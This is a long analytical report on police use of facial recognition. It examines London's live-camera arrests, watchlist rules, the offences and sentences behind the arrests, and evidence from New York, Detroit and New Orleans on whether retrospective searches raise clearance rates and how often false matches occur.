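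The Met's watchlist grew from 16,843 people on 6 January to 18,561 on 16 October, even though officers made about 1,500 arrests over that period, equivalent to about 8 per cent of the list. Either the Met added new names faster than it removed old ones, or it widened its criteria.

### Who would have been found anyway

The Met says that the people it arrested after alerts "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large" and that finding them would have taken much more officer time. No measurement supports either claim.

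In one of the Met's examples, cameras in Croydon found a woman who had been wanted since 2004 for missing a court date over an assault. In another, cameras at the 2025 Carnival found a man whom the courts had wanted since October 2015 for harassment. After so long, police were unlikely to be about to find either of them by other means, so the technology probably brought the arrests forward by years. But even an arrest that would otherwise never have happened can prevent very little crime. The woman was 36 when police arrested her, and Garbett calculates that she was probably about 15 at the time of the assault.

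During the same pilot, the cameras also found a more recent suspect, a man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November. Detectives would already have been looking hard for him and might have found him within days anyway. If he was dangerous, though, even a few days could matter more than the years gained in the older cases.

Jacques reports that 549 of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025 were wanted by the courts. Police would have had an address to visit for many of them, and some would have come to their attention again through a traffic stop or a new arrest. To judge how much the cameras helped, the Met would need to know how long people wanted for similar reasons usually stay at large when no camera finds them.

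In the British Transport Police trial, officers at the stations made 13 arrests for offences including theft and breaches of criminal behaviour orders, but none followed a facial match. The force also reported the arrest of four people wanted by other forces. It rightly left these arrests out of its facial recognition results. The same number of officers in Croydon or Catford would presumably have made some arrests without cameras too, but they could not have picked out hundreds of wanted strangers from the crowd.

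Figures for officer time are also missing. The Met claims that live facial recognition lets it make more arrests with the same resources. When Garbett asked how many officers attend deployments, the force said it could not give exact figures. It also does not record the hours spent supporting each deployment.

According to the log, the 2026 deployments lasted about 1,480 hours in total, so there was roughly one arrest an hour. If 20 officers attended each deployment, which is only a guess, an arrest took about 20 officer-hours, not counting preparation or time spent in custody suites. In the Croydon pilot, with an arrest every 35 minutes, it would have taken about 12. Whether this is efficient depends on how long officers otherwise take to find a wanted person, which might typically be 40 hours of tracing or just two visits to a known address. Officers at a deployment also deter crime and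 deal with other incidents, so not all their time should be counted toward the arrests.

The Met could measure how many arrests facial recognition adds by putting some people on the watchlist later than others, excluding anyone dangerous. Suppose it chose 2,000 people wanted for minor matters and added a random half to the list immediately and the rest six months later, while officers looked for both groups in the usual ways. If police arrested 300 of the first group and 250 of the second during those six months, the technology added 50 arrests. If cameras had found 100 of the 300, half of those 100 would have been arrested within six months anyway. The Met could also compare the two groups' arrest dates to see how much sooner the cameras found people.

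## Which offences the arrested people were wanted for

Arresting a man who robs someone every week will probably prevent more street crime than arresting someone who missed a court date years ago. Critics of live facial recognition say it mainly catches minor offenders. Garbett writes that the Met mostly uses it to arrest people for theft, not violent crime. Big Brother Watch (2025) said the cameras mostly flagged people who were not wanted for arrest, rather than "serious wanted criminals".

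In a Metropolitan Police announcement of January 2026, Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Met and nationally, credited the technology with removing over 1,700 "dangerous offenders" from London in about two years. That was roughly the total number of arrests up to then, so she was counting everyone arrested as dangerous, including the woman wanted since 2004 over an assault she probably committed at 15. In December 2024 the Met had described that year's 540 arrests more accurately, as "ranging from shoplifting to rape".

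Big Brother Watch's argument also has a gap, because the share of flagged people whom police arrest does not measure how serious the offences behind those arrests are. Some of the people officers let go are registered sex offenders whose past crimes were serious.

### Theft, breaches and violence against women

The Met's annual report sorts the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 by offence. According to Garbett, the largest group was theft, including burglary and handling stolen goods. The second largest was breaches of court orders and similar offences, including bail offences and sex offenders' failure to keep the police informed of their details. The report lists no arrests for terrorism. When the Met announced the report, it stressed that over a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse.

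Both descriptions can be true because they use different categories. Theft and breach are types of offence, while violence against women and girls is defined partly by who the victim is and includes several types of offence.

| Offence | Arrests | Of these, violence against women and girls |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, burglary and handling stolen goods | 30 | 0 |
| Breaches of orders and bail offences | 22 | 7 |
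| Assault | 16 | 10 |
| Sexual offences | 9 | 9 |
| Robbery | 5 | 0 |
| Drugs, fraud and other offences | 18 | 0 |

Theft is the largest group among the 100 arrests and breaches are the second largest, as Garbett says. But 26 of the arrests concern violence against women and girls, as the Met says. Theft accounts for well under half of the total, and assault, sexual offences and robbery together account for just as many arrests. Garbett's ranking therefore does not prove her broader claim that the technology is used mainly against theft. The theft group also includes home burglaries, so not all of it is minor.

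Theft would probably be the most common offence among those arrested even if the cameras picked out offenders at random. The Greater London Authority reports that 49.4 per cent of the offences recorded in London in the year to March 2026 were acquisitive crimes, which involve taking property, and 30.2 per cent were violent.

A watchlist holds only people police have already identified. A woman can usually name a partner who attacks her, so domestic abuse probably makes up a larger share of the arrests than of crimes overall, and robbery and phone theft by strangers a smaller share.

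The share of arrests that the Met attributes to violence against women and girls has grown. Jacques (2024), in *MPS makes more than 500 arrests this year using LFR technology*, reported just over 50 such arrests among the 540 made in 2024, or about one in ten. The Metropolitan Police put the share at 24 per cent of all arrests from the start of 2024 to April 2026. If both figures are right, the share among the later arrests was nearly 30 per cent. The police may have started to look for more of these suspects. The Met may also have widened the category, since the 2024 figure covered only "serious offences" of this kind and Jacques separately lists more than 50 sex offenders in breach of their conditions.

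The seriousness of an offence is not the most useful measure of how much an arrest reduces street crime. Much domestic abuse happens at home, so arresting an abusive partner may protect his victim from grave harm without reducing robbery or theft in public places. Arresting a pickpocket does more to reduce street crime, even though it prevents less grave harm. If the cameras did mainly catch thieves, as Garbett says, that would be a reason to expect some effect on theft, though some of those caught would be burglars and shoplifters rather than street thieves.

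### Missed court dates and broken conditions

The Met also sorts its arrests by why the person was on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the 962 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met, and 85 had breached court conditions. These numbers add up to 981, so about 19 people must have been in two groups.

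The largest of these groups, people wanted by the courts, is also the least informative about offences, because it includes anyone wanted for missing a hearing, whether the case concerns a stolen jacket or a stabbing. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judgment that upheld the Met's policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe a man on the watchlist whom a court wanted for breaching bail in a case where he was alleged to have inflicted grievous bodily harm on his brother. A table of offences could list him under either bail or serious violence.

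The woman wanted since 2004 was also on the list because she had missed a court date. In April 2025, cameras in Stratford picked out a man who, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition*, had arranged to buy a Rolex through Facebook Marketplace that January, attacked the seller with a machete and stolen the watch. The victim's injuries were life-changing. Police linked the man to a similar incident 25 days earlier, and he was on bail when the cameras found him. If he had kept up that pace, each month in custody would have prevented about one violent robbery. The two cases count equally in arrest totals, though there is no sign that the woman's arrest prevented any crime.

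Breaches of court orders vary just as much. Sexual harm prevention orders restrict what sex offenders may do. Police Professional's *Arrest landmark for MPS officers using live facial recognition* describes a 73-year-old man whose order barred him from being alone with a child under 14. When officers stopped him after an alert, he was with a six-year-old girl. In Croydon, cameras identified a man who had failed to report to a police station as his order required. His breach caused no direct harm, but the police cannot supervise a sex offender who stops reporting to them.

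Officers discover some breaches only by checking the person after an alert. One man's order banned software that hid his internet history, and officers who stopped him in Lewisham found a private browsing app on his phone. Garbett points out that courts made many such orders before live facial recognition became common, and may not have foreseen that the technology would lead to repeated stops.

The Metropolitan Police counted 37 breaches among the 173 arrests in the Croydon pilot, or 21 per cent, against 9 per cent in the annual figures for London as a whole. That gap is too wide to be chance, so either Croydon had more people under court conditions or the Met counted breaches more broadly there. After the pilot's first three months, the force said that a third of those arrested were wanted for violence against women and girls, and that other arrests were for burglary, carrying an offensive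 weapon and recall to prison. Neither announcement gives the number of arrests for robbery, assault or theft, the offences that matter most for the claim that the cameras cut crime in the town centre.

### Counting harm instead of arrests

A harm index gives serious offences more weight than minor ones. The Met already uses one, the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, to choose its hotspots. It weights each type of crime by the number of days in prison recommended for a first offender in English sentencing guidelines. Chiswick said in evidence to the High Court that the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred.

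Arrests can be weighted in the same way:

harm score = number of arrests × days in prison per offence

The next table applies weights to the same 100 invented arrests. The weights are also invented and much cruder than the real ones, which distinguish between many kinds of theft, assault and sexual offence.

| Offence | Arrests | Days per offence | Total days | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
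| Theft, burglary and handling | 30 | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| Breaches and bail offences | 22 | 10 | 220 | 2% |
| Assault | 16 | 20 | 320 | 3% |
| Sexual offences | 9 | 800 | 7,200 | 70% |
| Robbery | 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Other offences | 18 | 10 | 180 | 2% |

Theft and breaches make up 52 per cent of the arrests, but 5 per cent when the arrests are weighted by harm. Sexual offences and robbery make up 90 per cent of the harm-weighted total. It is therefore fair to say either that the system mostly catches minor offenders or that its main achievement is catching dangerous ones, depending on whether one counts arrests or harm.

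The result depends heavily on how police label a few arrests. If one of the 22 people in the breach group had missed a hearing for robbery, counting him as a robber would add 390 days to the total, more than all 30 theft arrests add. The score also includes every suspect as if they were guilty. If courts cleared three of the nine people arrested for sexual offences, the total would fall by almost a quarter.

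Harm scores measure how serious an alleged offence was, not how many offences the arrest will prevent. A man wanted for one serious assault from 15 years ago scores far higher than an active pickpocket, even if he has committed no crime since. To estimate the effect on street crime, the Met would need to combine the harm of each offence with the rate at which the person was still offending, which is the least certain part of the incapacitation formula.

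### Who gets onto a watchlist

The offences that arrested people were wanted for depend first on the rules for watchlists. Holgate and Farbey describe the Met's September 2024 policy on who can be on the watchlist for a crime hotspot. The officer who applies for a deployment must name the main types of crime in the hotspot, and the authorising officer must approve them. But only some of the people on the watchlist need to have a connection to those crimes.

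| People who can be on a hotspot watchlist | Must the offence match the hotspot's main crimes? |
|---|---|
| Suspects sought by the local police command for a recordable offence | Yes |
| Suspects in serious crimes | No |
| Anyone wanted by the courts | No |
| People under court orders that carry a power of arrest | Yes |
| Offenders whom police, probation and prisons manage jointly to protect the public | No |

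The rule on people wanted by the courts sets no minimum level of seriousness, and this group accounted for 57 per cent of arrests in the year to September 2025, so the policy almost guarantees many minor cases. The matching rule is also loose, because the 11 offence types an officer can choose from include fraud, immigration offences and bail offences as well as theft, violence and firearms.

The claimants' barrister objected that someone who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a list for a deployment in the north-east. The Met's barrister accepted that three of the groups did not need to have a link to the location. The judges held that the policy was lawful because its other rules, including a proportionality test, prevented arbitrary use. They said it was not for the court to decide whether this was an effective style of policing.

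The judges also considered evidence that the Met reuses its lists. They agreed that two lists of exactly the same length, each with more than 10,000 names, were "not easily explicable as coincidence", though they drew no legal conclusion from this. The matching lengths support Garbett's suspicion that the Met adds names to a single base list.

Across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the watchlists averaged 15,537 people and ranged from 13,419 to 19,199. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, calculated that the average deployment correctly identified 0.06 per cent of the people listed, or about nine. The offences of those arrested therefore depend on which few people happened to pass the cameras, and may not be typical of the whole list.

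The pool of wanted people also contains more minor and old cases than the flow of new ones does, because police look harder for dangerous suspects. In a steady state,

people on the list = new suspects per week × average weeks at large

Suppose courts and detectives add 10 people accused of serious offences and 50 accused of minor ones to the wanted list each week. If police take two weeks to find each person in the first group and 40 weeks to find each person in the second, the list will hold 20 people wanted for serious offences and 2,000 wanted for minor ones. The first group makes up a sixth of the new names but only 1 per cent of the list. People accused of the most serious crimes are also more likely to be held in custody until trial, so fewer of them can become wanted for missing a court date. Even if facial recognition worked perfectly, many of the people arrested through it would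 be people the police had not tried hard to find.

The deployment site also affects the mix of offences. A camera in a shopping street is well placed to find shoplifters who keep returning to the same shops. Events have different rules, which allow the list for a carnival or concert to include people suspected of offences that threaten public safety and people under orders meant to prevent violent or sexual crime. The list can also include anyone wanted by the courts, even in minor cases. Officers arrested 61 people over the two days of the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, and the Met says some were wanted for serious and violent offences.

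Comparing offences at different sites would show how much the location matters, but the Metropolitan Police's public logs do not allow this comparison. The force said in reply to an information request about the Carnival that it does not record the type of crime in them.

### Children and missing people

Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that children as young as 12 have been on police watchlists. The Met could not say how many children it had included in total, but each list contained 105 under-18s on average, less than 1 per cent of the names. Garbett infers that thousands of children may have been listed overall, which would follow if each list were new. But she also suspects that the Met reuses a base list, in which case many of the same children would appear repeatedly and the total could be a few hundred.

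Most of these children were probably suspects, wanted by the courts or under court orders. The policy also allows the Met to look for missing people, but officers told Garbett in 2026 that the lists contained no missing people and that the force had never deployed the cameras at a "missing person hotspot".

Garbett wants the law to keep children off watchlists altogether. Some robbers are under 18, so a ban would make facial recognition less useful against street crime. A narrower rule could allow police to include a child suspected of robbery or serious violence but not one who had missed a hearing for shoplifting. Counting the under-18s on each list by offence would show how many children this rule would keep off.

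### Prolific thieves

Supporters of the technology can fairly reply to the complaint about theft that a few people commit a large share of it. *Arrests up by a third during MPS summer crime crackdown* (Jacques, 2025) reports that police charged one man with 113 offences over ten days in Waltham Forest, north-east London. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrests up by a third during Met Police summer crime crackdown* lists the offences as shoplifting and burglary at two supermarkets. Another man had targeted one Co-op in Notting Hill 15 times.

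If the man in Waltham Forest committed all 113 offences, counting his arrest as just one greatly understates its value. With the invented weight of 10 days per theft, he would score 1,130, nearly as much as three robbers. The arrest of one such thief could account for the whole fall in supermarket incidents in Croydon's Fairfield ward in autumn 2025.

But these are extreme cases that the force chose to publicise, and Jacques attributes the crackdown's arrests to extra patrols and operations, not to facial recognition. The cases therefore don't show that live cameras usually catch such prolific thieves. If most people arrested for theft after an alert had stolen only once or twice, the effect on crime would be small. The Met could show how prolific they were by publishing how many offences police had linked to each of them in the previous year.

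Prolific shoplifters are probably easier targets for live facial recognition than prolific phone thieves. Shop staff see shoplifters repeatedly, and cameras film them indoors in good light, so police are more likely to know who they are. Police may never put a phone thief on a bicycle on a watchlist, even if he steals just as often, because they can't identify him.

Court orders could make live facial recognition more useful against known thieves. *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London after Met boosts local policing* describes how police in Camden, north London, concentrated on the people and places behind the most crime. One prolific offender there received four years in prison for theft and burglary, followed by 50 years of restrictions. A criminal behaviour order bans the offender from Camden, Westminster and several chains of shops. Under its rules, the Metropolitan Police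 can put someone with such an order on the watchlist for a hotspot where theft is a main crime. If a camera recognised this person at Oxford Circus, in Westminster, their presence would breach the order, so officers would not have to search a phone or wait for another theft. This could keep known thieves away from the places where they steal, although some would steal elsewhere.

### Charges and sentences

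Most arrests lead to a charge or a caution, but the share has fallen. The table combines figures from Jacques, the Metropolitan Police and Biometric Update's *London police mark 1K arrests through live facial recognition*. All totals run from the start of 2024.

| Date of the figures | Arrests | Charged or cautioned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 540 | 406 | 75% |
| Mid-2025 | Over 1,000 | 773 | About 77% |
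| October 2025 | Over 1,400 | Over 1,000 | About 71% |
| April 2026 | Over 2,100 | Over 1,400 | About 67% |

Between October 2025 and April 2026 the Met added about 700 arrests but only about 400 charges and cautions, equal to roughly 57 per cent of the arrests, based on rounded figures. The simplest explanation is delay, since detectives may take months to decide on a charge. More of the arrests may also have been on court warrants, which need no new charge. The least favourable explanation is that the larger number of deployments brought in weaker cases. Tracking the people arrested in a given month for a year afterwards would distinguish delay from a real decline.

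The totals also combine charges with cautions, which do not result in custody, and do not count convictions. The Met has publicised some sentences. The man found with the six-year-old girl received two years and had also admitted possessing an offensive weapon. The man with the private browsing app is serving 20 months, part of which may come from an earlier suspended sentence for harassment and stalking.

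Three other arrests in the Croydon pilot led to sentences. A man who had broken the conditions of his electronic tag, in a case involving strangulation and assaults on emergency workers, received 18 months. A registered sex offender received six months after police stopped him on suspicion of breaching his conditions. The man who had failed to report to the police station received four months. None of the five sentences was for theft or robbery.

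The five terms average just over 14 months, but police tend to choose cases that end in prison for their press releases. If one in five of the people arrested received a term of that length and served half of it, the average time in custody across everyone arrested would be about six weeks. In the earlier calculation, each person spent six extra months in custody, so 300 arrests prevented 1,500 offences. With six weeks each, they would prevent about 360, and fewer if police would soon have found some of these people without a camera.

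## Retrospective searches and the share of crimes solved

Live cameras can find only people police have already identified. But police in England and Wales close more than half of personal robberies without identifying a suspect, and in some of those cases a retrospective search might identify one. If this happens often enough, police should solve a larger share of crimes.

### How police count a solved crime

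A clearance rate depends on what police count as a solved crime. American police can clear a crime in two ways, according to the FBI's *Offenses Cleared*. To clear it by arrest, they must arrest at least one person, charge them with the offence and turn them over to a court. To clear it by "exceptional means", they must know who and where the offender is and have enough evidence for a charge, but be unable to make the arrest for a reason beyond their control, such as the offender's death or the victim's refusal to cooperate. Closing a file because the leads have run out does not count as clearing it.

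Exceptional clearances can raise a city's clearance rate without more arrests. Chicago's mayor attributed the city's homicide clearance rate of 77.4 per cent to extra detectives and a reorganisation. *Chicago is clearing more cases by giving up more often*, an article in the newsletter City That Works, disputes that account.

The FBI counts offences rather than people, so one arrest may clear ten robberies. Drug Policy Facts' *Definition of 'Clearance' in Crime Statistics* quotes the FBI as saying that a clearance may also concern a crime from an earlier year. Clearance figures from New York City (2025) show that police recorded 3,119 robberies in the first quarter of 2025 and cleared 1,570 of them by arrest, or 50 per cent. They also made arrests for 506 older robberies, and counting those raises the rate to 67 per cent. Police cleared 33 of the quarter's 63 murders, or 52 per cent, but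 the rate rises to 100 per cent when older cases are included.

The gap between the two robbery rates is 16 percentage points, which is more than facial recognition is likely to add. A police force that changed its counting method around the time it bought the software could therefore seem to have had great success with it.

The charge rate in England and Wales is a stricter measure. The Home Office's 10.5 per cent for robbery counts only cases that have led to a charge or summons, and some of the remaining cases are still open. Prosecutors there must also generally think a conviction is more likely than not before they approve a charge, whereas American police can arrest and charge someone on "probable cause", a lower standard. An arrest that follows a search could therefore be enough to clear a robbery in New York but not to secure a charge in England or Wales.

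### Where a search can fail

A search needs a usable picture, and a robber in a mask or hood may not leave one. Under the New York City Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), specialist staff return unsuitable pictures and ask for others. They normally search only arrest and parole photographs, so they will not find a robber whom police have never arrested.

If the software produces a likely candidate, a staff member compares the two faces in detail. Colleagues then review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. As in London, an approved match is only a lead, and the detective still has to find other evidence, make an arrest and secure a charge.

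The table follows 1,000 robberies through these steps.

| Step | Share that gets through | Robberies left |
|---|---|---|
| Police have a usable picture of an unknown robber | 30% | 300 |
| Staff approve a possible match | 26% | 78 |
| Detectives find other evidence | 60% | 47 |
| Police arrest the suspect | 90% | 42 |
| The suspect is charged | 80% | 34 |

The 26 per cent is New York's result for 2018. The next two shares multiply to 54 per cent, New York's ratio of arrests to possible matches that year. The split between those two shares is a guess, as are the shares for pictures and charges. Some of New York's failed requests probably involved poor pictures, so the example may count the effect of poor pictures twice.

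In this example, searches help to clear 34 robberies. But detectives would have solved some of them anyway, perhaps because a witness gave them the same name a day later. Only the other cases raise the clearance rate:

cases added = cases cleared after a match − cases among them that police would have cleared anyway

If police would have cleared half of the 34 cases anyway, the searches add 17 cleared cases and raise the clearance rate by 1.7 percentage points, for example from 30 to 31.7 per cent. The gain would be about 5 points if 60 per cent of robberies had usable pictures and a quarter of the cleared cases could have been solved by other means, but 0.3 points if those shares were 10 per cent and three-quarters.

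The gain would probably be smaller in England and Wales, where only about 13 per cent of personal robberies with an identified suspect have led to a charge. At that rate, the 78 matches would produce about ten charges, or five extra charges if police would have brought half of them anyway. More accurate software would add few charges, because most of the cases that don't lead to a charge fail after the match.

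### New York and Britain

New York's police have searched arrest photographs since 2011. Between October 2016 and October 2019 they ran 22,069 searches, or about 20 a day, according to S.T.O.P. (2020), a privacy group that obtained the figure through a lawsuit. The table combines figures for 2018 from Biometric Update's *NY Police Chief argues facial recognition improves safety without infringing rights* with figures for 2019 from the NYPD's *Facial Recognition*, a question-and-answer page.

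| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,024 | 9,850 |
| Possible matches | 1,851 | 2,510 |
| Possible matches per 100 requests | 26 | 25 |
| Arrests after a match | 998 | Not given |

About one request in seven had led to an arrest by the time the police commissioner, James O'Neill, published the 2018 figures. Police had made 998 arrests by then, and more may have followed.

In 2019, staff found 386 possible matches in robbery cases and 277 in felony assaults. At the rate of early 2025, New York has roughly 12,500 robberies a year, so the robbery matches equal about 3 per cent of a year's cases. If 54 per cent of those matches led to arrests, as in 2018, and each arrest cleared one robbery, the searches helped to clear about 1.7 per cent of robberies. If police would have solved half of those anyway, the technology added less than one percentage point to the clearance rate. The estimate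 would be higher if some arrests cleared several robberies.

For felony assault, the same calculation gives possible matches in only about 1 per cent of cases and arrests in 0.6 per cent. Victims of assault more often know their attacker, so police need the software less. O'Neill similarly wrote that the technology is uniquely powerful when a stranger commits sudden violence on the street. The figures give him some support, because searches produced more matches for robbery than for felony assault, even though felony assault is twice as common.

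New York has published little since. In February 2025 council member Tiffany Cabán told police officials that the figures on their website dated from 2019, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). That August the department told reporters that the technology had helped close multiple "high-profile, violent cases", according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition* (2025). That wording doesn't specify how many cases. If police now run many more searches than in 2019, the effect on robbery could be larger than the estimate above.

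British police run over 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office. That is more than 300,000 a year, about 30 times New York's requests in 2019. However, an officer may run several searches for one face, and the number of searches doesn't measure how many crimes police solved. If every search concerned a separate crime and led to an arrest as often as New York's requests did, police would make about 43,000 arrests a year. That equals about 1 per cent of the roughly 4.4 million crimes with a direct victim that police record in England and Wales. The share could be higher for robbery if police search for robbers more often than for other offenders.

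### Detroit

Detroit's police have almost stopped using facial recognition, so researchers can check whether clearances fell. The figures for 2020 come from BridgeDetroit, those for 2023 and 2024 from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), and those for 2025, up to 28 December, from its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025).

| Year | Searches | Searches with a possible match |
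|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

In 2020, 67 of the requests involved aggravated assaults and 37 involved robberies. The police report for 2025 lists three assaults, three murders and three robberies, one more robbery than BridgeDetroit counted.

The department attributes the fall to stricter rules that it adopted in August 2024 after settling a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. Police may no longer arrest someone based on a search alone, or put a person in a line-up just because they appeared in the search results. But the rules cannot explain the whole fall. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 60 searches by the end of July 2024, and they ran only 27 in the whole year. They had evidently cut back before the rules took effect, perhaps because of the lawsuits.

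Detroit's police say they have no data on how many arrests or convictions followed a search, but we can still estimate an upper limit for the searches' effect on the clearance rate. The City of Detroit (2025) counted 12,764 violent offences in 2023. If each of the 40 possible matches that year had cleared a violent crime that police could not have solved otherwise, the matches would have added 0.3 percentage points to the clearance rate. Losing nearly all of them would therefore barely change the city's figures.

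The available figures show no fall in clearances. The City of Detroit's *3rd Quarter numbers show 2025 violent crime in Detroit dropping* (2025) reports that police closed more than 70 per cent of non-fatal shootings in 2024, and credits prosecutors who had begun working inside police precincts. When police announced the 2024 crime figures, Chief Todd Bettison put the homicide clearance rate at 59 per cent (FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit leaders and police tout drop in violent crime statistics in 2024*). Mayor Mike Duggan later said the clearance rates for both homicides and shootings were well above 60 per cent (Deadline Detroit's *Detroit announces drop in carjackings and homicides in 2025*).

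These officials' statements are about shootings and killings, so clearances for robbery and ordinary assault could have changed differently. Much else also changed in Detroit. By the end of 2025 the police had filled 99 per cent of their posts, and detectives had fewer new cases because violent crime was falling. A federal database that compares marks on bullet casings produced 2,932 leads during the year, according to the City of Detroit's *Mayor Sheffield joins law enforcement, community partners to announce another historic drop* (2026), while facial recognition produced one. Detroit shows that a police force can solve more shootings with almost no face searches, but a force that used them in thousands of robberies might still solve more of those.

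### New Orleans

New Orleans lifted its ban on facial recognition in July 2022. None of the 13 searches that its police ran between October 2022 and July 2023 led to an arrest, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Detectives had requested 15 searches, but they cancelled one because they had identified the suspect by other means, and the department refused another because it concerned identity fraud, which the rules exclude.

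Of the 13 searches that went ahead, eight produced no match and two produced a wrong match. In a homicide case, the search suggested a man who had not been in the area, and police arrested someone else. The other two cases were still open. Politico's analysis of the first year found one arrest, according to WWL's *Is NOPD's use of facial recognition software a bust?*.

Thirteen searches without an arrest are too few to prove that the technology does not work, although critics took them as proof. If each search had the same one-in-seven chance of leading to an arrest as New York's requests in 2018, 13 searches would still produce no arrests about one time in seven. However, the technology contributed almost nothing to the city's clearance rate, and at that volume it could not have contributed much even if every search had succeeded.

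The rules partly explain the low numbers. Police could search only in cases involving one of 47 violent offences, so they could not use the software to identify a pickpocket. Investigators also had to "first exhaust all other methods of identification" and get a supervisor's permission, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Rafael Goyeneche, who heads a local crime commission, told WWL that the city had always intended the software to be a last resort.

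When detectives may search only as a last resort, they search only in hard cases, so they find fewer suspects and have a lower success rate. Each success is more valuable, though, because police would probably not have solved the case any other way. A force that searches as soon as it has a picture will report more matches, many of them in cases that a witness or a fingerprint would have solved. The request that New Orleans detectives cancelled was one of these easier cases. A larger force could estimate how many cases did not need a search by handling its non-urgent requests in random order and measuring the share that detectives solved while waiting.

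The official count also leaves out Project NOLA, a private camera network run by a former police officer. About 200 of its more than 5,000 cameras search for some 250 people in real time, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The police superintendent paused the network's automatic alerts to officers in April 2025. Stanley's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026), reports that the network played a part in dozens of arrests and that emails show officers still sending it photographs in November 2025.

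Those arrests suggest that facial recognition did more in New Orleans than the official records show, though mostly through live alerts. But they are no better evidence of solved crimes than the arrests in London, because nobody has published how many of the suspects police would have found without the network. In one email, an officer asked for video of a robbery suspect carrying a particular bag before the robbery. Such video may help to convict the suspect, but police had already identified him and had him in custody.

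### Studies of cameras and crime centres

A comparison group can show how many cases police solve without a technology. Most studies with such a group are about real-time crime centres, where analysts watch cameras, search databases and pass their findings to officers and detectives.

Guerette and Przeszlowski (2023), in *Does the Rapid Deployment of Information to Police Improve Crime Solvability?*, compared violent crimes in Miami that the centre helped investigate with a random sample of others. After adjusting for neighbourhood, type of crime and case features, they found that the odds of clearance were 66 per cent higher with the centre's help. Police did not clear those cases any faster.

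Police1, a trade website, describes the Miami result as a 66 per cent higher likelihood, which overstates it because the figure refers to odds. If police cleared 30 per cent of the comparison cases, the odds were 30 to 70. Raising those odds by 66 per cent would give a clearance rate of about 42 per cent, which is 12 points or 40 per cent higher. That would still be a large effect, but some of it may reflect which cases got help. Analysts can do more when a crime happened in front of a camera, and such a case may have been easier to solve from the start.

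The study's listed topics include CCTV and number plate readers but not facial recognition. Even if Miami's analysts also searched for faces, the result applies to the centre as a whole. *An Extended Impact Evaluation of Real-Time Crime Center (RTCC) Technologies* (Guerette, Przeszlowski and colleagues, 2025) again evaluated the centre's technologies rather than facial recognition in particular.

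Police1 reports that clearances in Chicago rose by 5 per cent for violent crime and 12 per cent for property crime after similar centres opened. If these are proportional increases, a violent crime clearance rate of 40 per cent would have risen to 42. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (2024), an evaluation of the Chicago centres, also treats each centre as a combination of technologies. Chicago's police had used facial recognition since 2013, before the centres opened, so comparing districts with and without a centre would not measure the effect of introducing it.

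Video on its own seems to make a large difference. *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)* (Barao and Mastroianni, 2025) found that killings and shootings in Hartford, Connecticut, were over four times more likely to be cleared when there was video. Video can show a car, a direction of escape or a distinctive jacket without a face search. It also tends to come from busy places with more witnesses, which may explain part of the difference. The finding supports the idea that video helps detectives, but it doesn't show how much facial recognition would add.

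Connealy, Arietti and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on CCTV has tested whether it prevents crime, not whether it helps police solve it. They matched shootings in Chicago to examine how cameras and gunshot detectors affect investigations, separately and together. Nobody appears to have published a similar study that isolates the effect of facial recognition on clearance rates for robbery or assault.

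Kim and Joo's finding that clearance rates fell after bans is the closest to direct evidence, because the bans concerned facial recognition itself. But the pandemic could also explain the fall, and many forces rarely used the software. A ban in a city that searched as rarely as Detroit or New Orleans could not have noticeably lowered its overall clearance rate, so a large fall there would point to another cause.

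To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the robbery clearance rate from 30 to 31.7 per cent, as in the worked example, researchers would need about 11,600 robberies in which detectives could use face searches and the same number in which they could not. Together, that is almost two years of robberies in New York. Comparing a city's clearance rate before and after it adopts the technology would not be enough, because the rate can change by far more than 1.7 percentage points for other reasons. In Baltimore, the share of aggravated assaults that police cleared rose from 60 to 72 per cent in 2025 alone, according to *Baltimore Police's 2025 Clearance Rates Beat National Averages*.

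## False matches, who they fall on and what audits found

A wrong match costs police time and can lead officers to stop or arrest an innocent person. Police and their critics often describe the same errors with very different numbers. In Western Australia, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. That gives two error figures:

false alert rate = false alerts ÷ faces scanned = 9 ÷ 1,380,882 = 0.00065%

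false share of alerts = false alerts ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ 292 = 3.08%

Both figures are correct, although one is about 4,700 times the other. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions in passing that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how Australian police calculated their error rate. The same gap appears in the British figures.

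| Police force and period | False alerts | False alert rate | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 9 | 0.00065% (1 in 153,000 faces) | 3.1% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 10 | About 0.0003% (1 in 300,000) | 0.5% |
| Met, January to October 2026 | 17 | About 0.0004% (1 in 274,000) | 0.6% |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to July 2026 | 2 | About 0.0003% (1 in 339,000) | 0.8% |

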